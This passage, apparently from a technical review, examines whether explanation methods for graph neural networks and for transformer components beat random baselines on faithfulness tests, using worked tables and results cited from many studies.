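After three layers, a node's list depends on everything up to three edges away. The network then classifies each node from its list, or pools all the lists to classify the whole graph. An explanation is either a subgraph, such as one ring of a molecule, or a mask over the edges, like GNNExplainer's.

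### Fidelity scores and the size of the explanation

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) recommends two scores, the graph versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Fidelity+ is the drop in the probability of the originally predicted class when the experimenter removes the explanation, and Fidelity− is the drop when only the explanation remains. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−.

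Both scores depend on how much of the graph the explanation covers. Suppose a molecule has ten bonds, and the probability of "toxic" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 if one critical bond is missing. The other nine don't matter. A method marks three bonds in each molecule and includes the critical one a fifth of the time:

| Explanation | Contains the critical bond | Average Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|
| Method, three bonds | 20% | 0.16 |
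| Random, one bond | 10% | 0.08 |
| Random, three bonds | 30% | 0.24 |
| Whole molecule | 100% | 0.80 |

The method looks twice as good as random when compared with a single random bond, but it is worse than a random explanation of the same size. Marking the whole molecule gets the best score, a flaw in Fidelity+ that *Zorro* (2021) points out. Yuan and colleagues therefore advise comparing explanations that cover the same share of the graph. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad benchmark that includes a comparison of this kind and checks whether the marked parts support the prediction better than random evidence does.

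### Comparisons with random subgraphs

Yuan and colleagues tested seven methods against random scores on six datasets, with explanations that covered 30% of each graph. The methods beat random in 34 of 41 comparisons on Fidelity+ and in 40 of 41 on Fidelity−. Six of the eight failures, five on Fidelity+ and one on Fidelity−, were on two synthetic datasets, BA-2Motifs and BA-Shapes. In BA-2Motifs, each graph is a random base with either a five-node "house" or a five-node ring attached, and the attached shape determines the label. In BA-Shapes, the network predicts which part of a house, if any, each node belongs to.

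| Method | BA-2Motifs, Fidelity+ | BA-2Motifs, Fidelity− | BA-Shapes, Fidelity+ | BA-Shapes, Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.490 | 0.539 | 0.188 | 0.257 |
| SubgraphX (searches for connected subgraphs) | 0.864 | 0.069 | 0.317 | −0.079 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.497 | 0.534 | 0.293 | −0.002 |
| PGExplainer (learns a mask over edges) | 0.113 | 0.023 | 0.202 | 0.066 |
| GNN-GI (based on gradient × input) | 0.047 | 0.519 | 0.172 | 0.132 |
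| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.418 | 0.041 | 0.279 |

DeepLIFT on BA-Shapes is the only case below random on both scores. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the method having been developed for image classification, so that it ignores graph structure. That can't fully explain the low scores, because on BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer and GNN-GI, both designed for graphs, had an even lower Fidelity+ than DeepLIFT.

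When the task was to classify whole graphs, GNNExplainer beat random on Fidelity+ by at most 0.011 on four of the five datasets and did worse than random on the fifth. He and Mishne confirmed in experiments on simple networks that its masks can record little more than the sign of each edge's gradient, which may explain these scores. Such a mask gives many edges nearly equal values, so it provides little information about which of the helpful edges matter most.

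Some networks produce an explanation as part of each prediction, which ought to make the explanation faithful by design. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing such explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. Of the networks tested, GISST learns an importance score for each edge, while ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN match parts of the graph to prototypes learned from the training data. Besides the two fidelity scores, the tests included "unfaithfulness", which measures how much the class probabilities shift when only the explanation remains. Explanations did better than random in 27 of 42 comparisons, the same in five and worse in ten. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

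The paper reports that GISST had the best unfaithfulness score on a dataset called BaMS but was 45% worse than random. However, its results table shows GISST beating random subgraphs there, with a score of 0.11 against 0.13 (lower is better). The 45% figure is close to the result on BBBP, a dataset of drug molecules, where GISST scored 0.22 and random subgraphs 0.15, but GISST had the worst score of the four networks there. ProtGNN is a better example of how raw scores can mislead. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, it had a perfect score of 0.00, but so did random subgraphs.

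The most severe failure was one version of PIGNN on BA-2Motifs. The network classified every graph correctly, but its explanations scored worse than random on all three measures. Removing the explanation changed the outcome for about 1% of graphs, and keeping only the explanation changed it for 59%. With random subgraphs, the figure was 50% in both tests.

The random subgraphs scored 50% in every run, whether the experimenters removed them or kept only them. A network that gave every damaged graph the same label would also score 50%, since half the graphs have that label. The random score may therefore measure the network's reaction to damage. The explanations still fail, because the network hardly ever needed the parts it had marked and usually got the answer wrong with those parts alone.

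Christiansen and colleagues suggest that explanations of this type may be faithful to the prototypes but lose that faithfulness when the network translates a prototype back into nodes and edges.

### Graphs the network has never seen

A fragment of a molecule can be further from the training data than a photograph with some pixels greyed out. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found that a network trained on MUTAG represented valid toxic fragments of molecules more like non-toxic molecules and classified them as non-toxic. As a result, standard fidelity tests gave strange rankings. Random scores ranked first on BA-2Motifs. On a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the top-ranked explanation by far was the inverted ground truth, which marks the irrelevant edges as important.

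Their remedy adapts ROAR. They remove the top-ranked share t of edges from every graph, continue training the existing network on the altered graphs, and measure

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy

A higher score means the removed edges were more informative. On synthetic graphs with a planted house or grid, removing irrelevant edges first lowered accuracy only without the extra training. When the planted shapes were removed first, accuracy dropped sharply even with the extra training, after 10% of the edges were gone.

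Random removal did more damage than removal guided by Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, occlusion or either of two mask-learning methods, RCExplainer and PGExplainer. GNNExplainer did about as well as random removal. The evidence is weaker for the two mask-learning methods, because the paper elsewhere describes them as performing well on the same score.

Random removal also matched the known answer on every dataset that had one except Benzene, so the test could hardly distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one. Removing one edge is enough to break a shape, and a ring of six survives the random removal of 30% of edges only about 12% of the time. A method could therefore match random removal by removing a single edge of the ring in most graphs, which makes scoring worse than random a fairly serious failure. Alternatively, methods may score worse than random because the pattern of missing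 edges reveals the label to the retrained network, as masks did for images, although this didn't stop the known answer from scoring well.

The networks also performed well with edges missing. After extra training, accuracy on MUTAG was still 85% with a random half of the edges removed, and scores on the digits changed by only about 0.01, a difference too small to be much evidence about any method.

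Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs by filling in removed node features with values drawn from the rest of the dataset. Their score is the share of random fills that leave the prediction unchanged. The baseline is an empty explanation, for which the test randomises every feature. These are the results for a graph convolutional network (GCN), which weights messages by the number of neighbours each node has, on two networks of scientific papers linked by citations:

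| Explanation | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × input | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Zorro | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Gradient × input scored the same as the empty explanation in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, and the gradient never scored more than 0.02 higher. But these methods may have failed because of the scale of their scores. For a mask M, the test feeds the network M·x + (1 − M)·z, where x is the real value and z the random one. A mask whose values are all close to 0.01 keeps only about 1% of each feature, so it is almost empty even if it ranks the features well. When Rathee and colleagues used rankings instead, on film reviews converted to graphs, the gradient did better than GNNExplainer, reversing the earlier order. With the same type of network, the gradient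 scored 0.39 on comprehensiveness (higher is better) and 0.02 on sufficiency (lower is better), while GNNExplainer scored −0.01 and 0.56.

### Motifs that the network ignores or doesn't need

A planted shape is a reliable ground truth for testing explanations only if the network uses it. On BA-2Motifs, a network can learn to detect houses and predict "ring" whenever there isn't one. The ring then does not affect the prediction, so an explanation that leaves it out is correct.

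Rathee and colleagues guard against this by planting edges that measurably change the network's predictions. They took nodes that the network had misclassified, linked each one to ten training nodes with the same true label, and retrained the network. On Cora, the GCN then classified 79 of 88 of these nodes correctly, which is good evidence that it was using the new links. GNNExplainer's top 20 nodes included 84% of the planted neighbours, compared with 32% for Integrated Gradients and 25% for SmoothGrad. Without a random baseline, it is unclear whether 25% is better than chance.

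A subgraph that the network uses may not be necessary for the prediction, because another copy in the graph can take its place. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that a minimal subgraph that determines the class can have a faithfulness of zero if faithfulness requires an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary.

Redundancy can also push a sensible explanation below random. Take a molecule with 20 bonds and two nitro groups, each with two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and a network that answers "mutagenic" if at least one group is intact. An explanation marks one group and four bonds around it, leaving the other group alone:

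| Six bonds | Removing them changes the answer | Keeping only them preserves the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One nitro group and its surroundings | 0% | 100% |
| Random | 25% | 15% |

The explanation is perfect on one score and worse than random on the other. PGExplainer shows the same pattern on BA-2Motifs, with the best Fidelity− of any method and a Fidelity+ far below random. Each of those graphs has only one planted shape, so the replacement evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a part of the shape that PGExplainer left out of its explanation.

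### Two ways to remove an edge

If a node averages the messages from its neighbours, deleting an edge removes one message and gives the others more weight. An experimenter can avoid this reweighting by blocking the message and leaving the weights unchanged. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) show that choosing between deleting the edge and blocking its message can change which explanation looks better.

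Suppose nodes A and B each average the messages from two neighbours, and the output is the sum of the averages. A receives 4 and 4, and B receives 3 and 1, so the output is 4 + 2 = 6.

| Edge removed | Drop in output, edge deleted | Drop in output, message blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either edge into A | 0 | 2 |
| Edge into B with message 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Edge into B with message 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Random edge, on average | 0 | 1.5 |

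The edge that brings 3 to B matters most under deletion, while the edges into A matter most under blocking. Either choice does no better than a random edge when tested with the other kind of removal.

The two kinds of removal are equivalent in networks that add up messages with fixed weights. Di Mauro and colleagues used nine such networks as controls, and the two results agreed to within 0.00001. They then built two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges, one for each kind of removal, and tested each version with both kinds on networks whose weights depend on the graph. In nine of the 11 combinations of network and dataset, each version did better than the other on the test that used its own kind of removal.

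The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric blocks messages, whereas fidelity tests often delete edges. This mismatch is the graph counterpart of the one between fill and baseline in images, and it could affect many published scores because PyTorch Geometric is a standard software library. In seven of the 11 combinations, the same GNNExplainer ranking scored differently under the two kinds of removal. Di Mauro and colleagues compare rankings with each other, so their results don't show how often a mismatch would make a ranking score below random.

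### Whether faithfulness is the right goal

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, argue that fidelity scores are not interchangeable. They prove that changing how a test alters the graph can move an explanation's score from one end of the scale to the other. The effects in their experiments were milder. In one, two networks traded first and second place when the test only deleted edges outside the explanation, rather than also swapping in parts of other graphs, but their scores differed by just two or three points on a 100-point scale.

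Azzolin and colleagues also show that Fidelity+ does not penalize explanations for including irrelevant edges. In a one-layer network that classifies the first node in a chain of 100, only the first edge can affect the answer. Deleting that edge alone and deleting all 99 edges both leave the node isolated, so a perfect explanation and a useless one get the same score. They suggest deleting a fixed number of random edges from the explanation instead. When they expanded one network's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, this score fell from 54 to 34, while a common variant of Fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21. Comparing the explanation with a random subgraph of equal size would also reveal the problem, since 99 random edges would score just as well.

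They claim that a perfectly faithful explanation can be worthless. Some graph networks are injective, meaning they never give two different neighbourhoods the same internal representation. Every edge within reach then affects the output at least slightly, so a strictly faithful explanation has to include all of them. For a network that classifies whole graphs, the explanation is the entire graph. It would be the same whatever the network had learned, so it would also fail the tests that randomise a network's weights.

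The proof applies only to strict faithfulness, and Azzolin and colleagues accept that users can settle for a smaller explanation that is faithful enough. Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree leads to the same conclusion. An edge that shifts the probability by 0.4 still matters more than one that shifts it by 0.0001, and a removal test can measure the difference.

The proof also doesn't cover networks with two modules, in which an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier receives only that subgraph. In these networks, a strictly faithful explanation can be small and informative. In practice, information from the rest of the graph often reaches the classifier too, for example when it pools nodes from outside the explanation. Pooling only the nodes in the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases.

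### Explanations that only encode the answer

*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes another way two-module networks can fail. Suppose every graph contains some red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor can count the colours, then pass on the violet node for "yes" and the green node for "no". The classifier only has to recognise the node it receives. The network is always right, but its explanation never includes the red and blue nodes that determine the answer.

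They prove that several published designs can reach the lowest possible error this way. The same failure occurred in ordinary training when they tuned the networks to give small explanations. One network, SMGNN, learned to pass green and violet nodes on while classifying 98.9% of graphs correctly. On handwritten digits, SMGNN highlighted the background, but another network, GSAT, highlighted the digits, so the failure isn't inevitable.

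Fidelity− can miss these explanations because it tests only one altered graph. When only the green node is left, there are zero red and zero blue nodes. The extractor treats this tie as "no", so the prediction stays the same and the explanation passes. Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) instead, which adds back different parts of the original graph and records the largest change in the prediction. If the graph had five red nodes and three blue ones, adding only the blue nodes to the green one would change the prediction.

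| Network and data | Explanations rejected by EST | Rejected by Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 87% | 54% |
| SMGNN, digits | 99.5% | 69% |
| GSAT, digits | 2.4% | 1.3% |

They also trained networks deliberately to give irrelevant explanations. On MUTAG, Fidelity+ rejected about 5% of these and EST at least 94%.

EST can reject a faithful explanation if one of the altered graphs is unfamiliar to the network, and it can't detect unnecessary parts of an explanation. The low rejection rate for GSAT on the digits dataset suggests that EST rarely rejected faithful explanations there. Running EST on random subgraphs of the same size would show whether the explanations it rejects are any worse than random ones.

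## Tests on attributions to a model's internal components

Attribution methods can also score parts of a network instead of parts of its input. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The transformer's components read from this stream and add their results to it. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the numbers in the residual stream as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is supposed to perform one task.

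Correlations between attributions to internal components and the components' measured effects range from clearly negative to about 0.7. The range is wide partly because some scores include only what a component adds directly to the output, while others also include its effects on later layers.

### Direct and total effects

Researchers usually measure a component's effect by activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, such as a sentence and the same sentence with a different name, copy the component's value from the second run into the first, and record how much the output changes. This is a removal effect, with the replacement taken from the second input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, uses this kind of replacement because, unlike zero or random noise, it is a value the component could really take. But exact patching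 needs a separate run for every component or connection, and even a small language model has tens of thousands of connections.

Direct attribution needs only one run. If the model is choosing between two words, the score of component i is

sᵢ = vᵢ · (u₊ − u₋)

where vᵢ is what the component adds to the residual stream at the last token, and u₊ and u₋ are the vectors that turn the stream into scores for the two words. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads this way but does not assume that the scores add up to the effect of an intervention, because later components can respond to a change and the final normalisation rescales everything.

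Attribution patching estimates the patching effect from a gradient:

effect of i ≈ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) · ∂m/∂aᵢ

where aᵢ and aᵢ′ are the component's values on the two inputs and m is the output measure. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. The gradient runs back through all the later layers, so the estimate includes indirect effects, but it assumes that they grow in a straight line.

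Suppose an early component writes E = 1 to the stream. Two late components read E, and one writes 2E while the other writes E. The output is 0.2E plus what the two late components write, or 3.2. On the other input, all three components write 0.

| Component | Direct attribution | Attribution patching | Measured patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Late A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
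| Late B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each direct score correctly measures what its component adds to the output, but the scores have a rank correlation of −0.5 with the patching effects. The top-ranked component, late A, has an effect of 2, slightly below the average of 2.07 for a randomly chosen component.

Attribution patching gets this example right because everything in it is linear. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a known failure of the method when attention is saturated. If a head gives a token a weight of 0.001, the gradient of that weight with respect to the token's attention score is close to zero. Patching that raises the score by 6.9 increases the weight to 0.5, but the gradient-based estimate is only 0.008.

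Direct attribution is sometimes a better choice than patching. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the heads that settle a conflict between contradictory examples in a prompt. Patching an earlier head that detects the conflict removes the conflict, so that head would look important too. The paper calls such results false positives and uses direct attribution instead. Patching would be right that the earlier head affects the answer, but the paper is looking only for the heads that settle the conflict.

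### Attribution and patching in reward models

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared direct attribution with patching in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Reward models score answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream, so each component's contribution is easy to calculate.

For the patching test, Nadaf took a pair of answers and replaced one component's activations on the preferred answer with its activations on the rejected one. Each model has 64 components, an attention layer and an MLP layer at each of 32 depths. These are the rank correlations between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of the patching effects:

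| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Nadaf writes that two of these correlations are significant, both negative. At the usual 5% level, three are significant, all negative: both results for helpfulness and Skywork's result for correctness. Only Skywork's result for helpfulness (p = 0.0002) remains significant after correcting for six tests.

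In that case, the last three MLP layers had the highest attributions but almost no patching effect, while the first MLP layer had the largest patching effect and an unremarkable attribution. As in the three-component example, late layers write directly to the output, while early layers affect it through all the components that read from them. Nadaf adds that parallel paths in the model can compensate for a missing late layer.

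Compensation can't explain the result for the last MLP layer, because only the final normalisation and scoring step come after it. A more likely reason is that the layer adds a similar amount to both answers. It would then have a large attribution for either answer, but swapping one value for the other would change little.

The early-layer effects may be inflated. Patching the first MLP layer changed the reward by 30.3, although the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness was only 6.4. The two answers contain different words, so swapping a whole layer's activations gives the model a mixture of two texts, which is probably out of distribution. Nadaf's software can check for patched activations that lie far from normal ones, and running that check on these layers would help show whether the effects are inflated.

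The experiment also used only one pair of answers for each correlation. Patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair, so covering the roughly 695 pairs in the rest of the study would have taken about 350 hours per model. With one pair, a single extreme component can change the conclusion. For ArmoRM on correctness, the ordinary correlation was +0.42 (p = 0.0005), while the rank correlation was +0.125 and not significant. The results are a good reason not to substitute direct attribution for patching, but weak evidence that direct attribution generally ranks components in reverse order.

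### Choosing what to put in a component's place

The measured effect of removing a component depends on what replaces it, as it does for pixels and words. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) removed single components of GPT-2 on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Rankings based on setting components to zero had a correlation of only 0.59 with rankings based on patching in values from another input. Replacing each component with its average value instead raised the correlation to 0.83. An attribution that perfectly predicted the effect of zeroing would therefore still get a mediocre score in a patching test.

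A coding mistake can distort ablation results more than the choice of replacement does. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of setting an attention head to zero. Each head's output occupies its own block of numbers until a final projection mixes the blocks, so zeroing a block after the projection removes part of every head's output. The effects of zeroing before and after the projection had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

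The same paper shows that careful tests can give stable results. With the correct version, the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.974. The five heads with the largest effects on the first half also had larger effects on the second half than randomly chosen heads did, even when those heads came from the same layers.

### SHAP scores for sparse-autoencoder features

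*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests attributions to SAE features in GPT-2 Small. The researchers trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to recognise positive film reviews from the features active at the last token. They explained each classifier with SHAP and other methods, then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this raised the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

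| Correlation with the measured effects | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, size only | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| SHAP, with direction | −0.054 | −0.157 |
| Classifier's own weights, with direction | 0.410 | – |

As with the linear classifier, SHAP scores for the neural network did not correlate significantly with the direction of the effects. The sizes of the network's scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

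The way the study averages SHAP scores may explain the failure on direction. For a linear classifier, a feature's score on one sentence is

weight × (activation − average activation in the background data)

The study averaged this over 2,000 sentences of the same kind as the background data, so the difference in brackets was close to zero and its sign depended on which 100 sentences were in the background sample. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 has a mean score of +0.04 if its background average is 0.48, and −0.04 if its background average is 0.52. The classifier's weights don't have this problem, which fits their much better correlation with direction.

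Among the features active in a sentence, single-sentence SHAP scores had a mean correlation with the direction of ablation effects of +0.14 for the linear classifier and +0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for averaged scores. The averaged scores therefore tended to give the wrong direction. But all 100 test sentences shared one set of averaged scores, and a new background sample could reverse many of their signs at once. Tests with other background samples are needed to establish whether the averaged scores rank features in reverse.

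The attributions also explained the classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2's word preferences. If a classifier relies on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to choose the next word, a faithful explanation of the classifier would still fail the test.

In another experiment, the authors changed the sentiment of a sentence and checked whether SHAP could find the SAE features whose activation had changed. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time when they added a phrase, but 52% of the time, barely better than chance, when they deleted a sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

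### Circuits compared with random circuits

A circuit test keeps the chosen connections, patches all the others, and checks how much of the model's behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the model's preference for the correct answer, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything patched. They measure f for circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and report the area between this curve and the line f = 1, so lower is better. They also built a small model with a known circuit. There the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so higher is better.

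| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same with Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
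| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | – | – | 0.28 |

Across the ordinary models and tasks, methods beat random circuits in 83 of 86 comparisons, often by a wide margin. All three exceptions came from information flow routes, a method that keeps a connection when the vector one component writes closely resembles the vector the next one reads. It doesn't intervene on the model or compare inputs, so it can pick connections that carry a lot of information unrelated to the task.

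A circuit that recovers nothing until it includes more than half of the connections gets about 0.75 on this measure. Random circuits score about the same, so those with up to half of the connections recover almost nothing. The circuits that information flow routes found for Llama 3.1 on IOI scored 0.83, which is possible only if faithfulness falls below 0, or rises above 2, at some sizes. These circuits were therefore actively misleading at those sizes.

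On the known circuit, exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, although its gradient approximation scored 0.73. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for exact patching, which is slow, and note that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. However, using too few examples should only push the score towards 0.5. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, almost the same as the approximation, so a sign error is worth ruling out. This result comes from a single small model, and exact patching had the best score of any method for GPT-2 on IOI.

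Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested four circuits that researchers had found by hand against 100 random circuits. The circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and for choosing a later year were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The other two, for repeating a pattern and for completing the documentation of a Python function, were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the connections.

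Removal gave a less clear result. Removing the documentation circuit did no more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the whole model. Shi and colleagues suggest that almost every connection in a circuit may be essential, so removing a random circuit that contains a few of those connections does similar damage. When they drew the random circuits only from connections outside the documentation circuit, removing the documentation circuit did clearly more damage than removing a random one.

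None of the four circuits passed all three of the stricter tests, which required a circuit to perform as well as the full model, to leave no information about the task behind when removed, and to contain no unnecessary connections. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit without making it less faithful. For both the year and IOI circuits, patching the entire model did less damage than patching the circuit alone, but only when the replacement values came from another input, not when they were zero. The size of a knockout effect alone therefore can't measure a circuit's quality. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the IOI circuit's faithfulness also changes when experimenters patch connections instead of components, or patch every token position instead of selected ones.

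### Circuits with negative faithfulness

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and EAP-GP, to rank the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. EAP-IG is attribution patching with Integrated Gradients, and EAP-GP changes the integration path to avoid saturation. The area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP, out of a maximum of about 10.4. On a version of the model trained to resist harmful changes to its inputs, the areas were 0.60 and −0.70.

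These results are weak evidence about EAP-GP itself. The method had no public code, so Elimadi wrote a new version, which uses one shared path instead of a separate path for each component, as the original does. Elimadi warns that a bug could have caused the results and draws no conclusion about the method.

EAP-IG also did badly with small circuits. Its faithfulness was negative for every circuit of up to 64 connections, and −0.97 when only the top connection remained. The other input in this experiment swaps the two names, so the model's output favors the wrong name at a faithfulness of 0, and favors it even more strongly at negative values. Random circuits of this size would probably score close to 0, given how little they recovered in Mueller and colleagues' tests, so EAP-IG's circuits are probably worse than random.

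Elimadi attributes this to ranking connections by the absolute size of their scores, which lets in some that work against the right answer. In ROAR, by contrast, taking absolute values moved below-random results above random. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) makes a related criticism of Mueller and colleagues' distance score, which also ranks connections by absolute size. A method that correctly finds a harmful component will include it early and score worse as a result. The benchmark's alternative score, the area under the faithfulness curve, favours components that help the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the area score for finding what makes a model perform well, and the distance score for explaining everything the model does.

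The small areas also reflect the logarithmic scale on which Elimadi plotted circuit size. Circuits of up to 64 connections take up 40% of that axis, though they contain less than 0.2% of the network. The EAP-IG curve's area, 0.87 out of 10.4, would be about 0.95 out of 1 on an ordinary scale. With 1,000 connections, about 3% of the network, the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour. But the method failed at the left end of the curve, which matters to someone who wants a circuit small enough to read.

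### Attribution graphs that predict interventions

The best evidence for component attributions comes from attribution graphs, which trace how earlier features combine to activate a later one. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built such graphs for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. They replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer using sparse features, and held the attention weights fixed. The remaining computation is linear for a given model input, so they could split a feature's input exactly into contributions from earlier features.

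The graphs were checked by removing features from the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. Across 30 target features, the average rank correlation was 0.66 for graphs built with 500 backward passes and 0.69 for those built with 1,500. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed this kind of graph for language models in 2025, reported a similar average of 0.72. These are strong results, since the effects of removing the same component in two different ways can have a correlation of only 0.59.

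Attribution graphs have an advantage over direct attribution because their influence formula adds up every path from a source to its target, as CAGE does for sentences. The totals therefore include an early feature's effects through later ones. The target is also a single feature inside the model, which is easier to explain than the final output. For target features that represent parts of the image, other features accounted for only 46% of the input after pruning. Another 30% was error, either from imperfect transcoders or from features that the search had left out.

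Holding attention fixed leaves out any influence that works by changing where the model attends. *Whose Effect Is It?* measured this loss in its experiments and found that patching a whole internal state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. But when interventions were made along directions learned by training, much of their unintended effect ran through the attention weights, so a graph with fixed attention could miss it.

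*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also reports substantial agreement between attributions and interventions across 300 conversations. It tests the 40 strongest links between layers in each graph by slightly increasing one feature and measuring the change in the input to another. Gradient-based scores are better suited to small changes, so removing the feature would be a harder test. Including weak links would also make the test harder.

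Mazur and colleagues also tried using a graph to correct errors. FLUX.1 tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and compared several ways of choosing the three on 240 images each:

| How they chose the other three features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the feature for red | 56.2% | 0.0% |
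| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the feature for red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over the next best method on colour was not statistically significant, but interventions on the features chosen with it destroyed the object less often. Choosing features by how often they were active together came close without using attribution, so a high success rate after an intervention is only modest evidence for the graph used to choose that intervention.

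## How often papers report a random baseline

No known study counts how many papers on explanation methods compare their results with a random ranking. Several reviews count related things, such as how many papers run any numerical test. These counts set an upper limit on how many papers could have used a random baseline, but they can't show how many failures went unnoticed.

### What the reviews counted

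*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers papers published at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 58% included a quantitative test, 22% included a user study, and 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few heat maps that looked sensible. The 42% without a quantitative test can't have compared a faithfulness score with a random one.

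Many of the quantitative tests didn't measure faithfulness either. Nauta and colleagues list 62 papers that compared explanations with what people expected to see, which measures plausibility. They list 31 that removed or added features in order of importance. The total for removal tests is 55 if we include papers that removed one feature at a time, or removed or kept the whole explanation at once. That is 15% of the 361 papers in this part of the review, and only those papers could have run a removal test on a random ranking. Nauta and colleagues recommend testing a random ranking, but they didn't record which papers did.

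The 15% figure is approximate. The reviewers read only the main text of each paper, and some authors put their controls in an appendix. They also searched for titles containing forms of "explain" or "interpret", a search that would miss "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". The review stops in 2020, before most of the language models that people now try to explain were released.

Later reviews don't show how often papers report a random baseline either. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications that introduce or use evaluation metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The collection excludes papers without a metric, so it can't show what share of papers run a test. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found user studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, about a thirtieth of the 22% that Nauta and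 colleagues found in the earlier review. The larger study searched a much wider literature and found only 253 papers that mentioned human studies or feedback, whereas Nauta and colleagues read every paper they included. A count of random baselines could vary just as much depending on how reviewers chose their papers.

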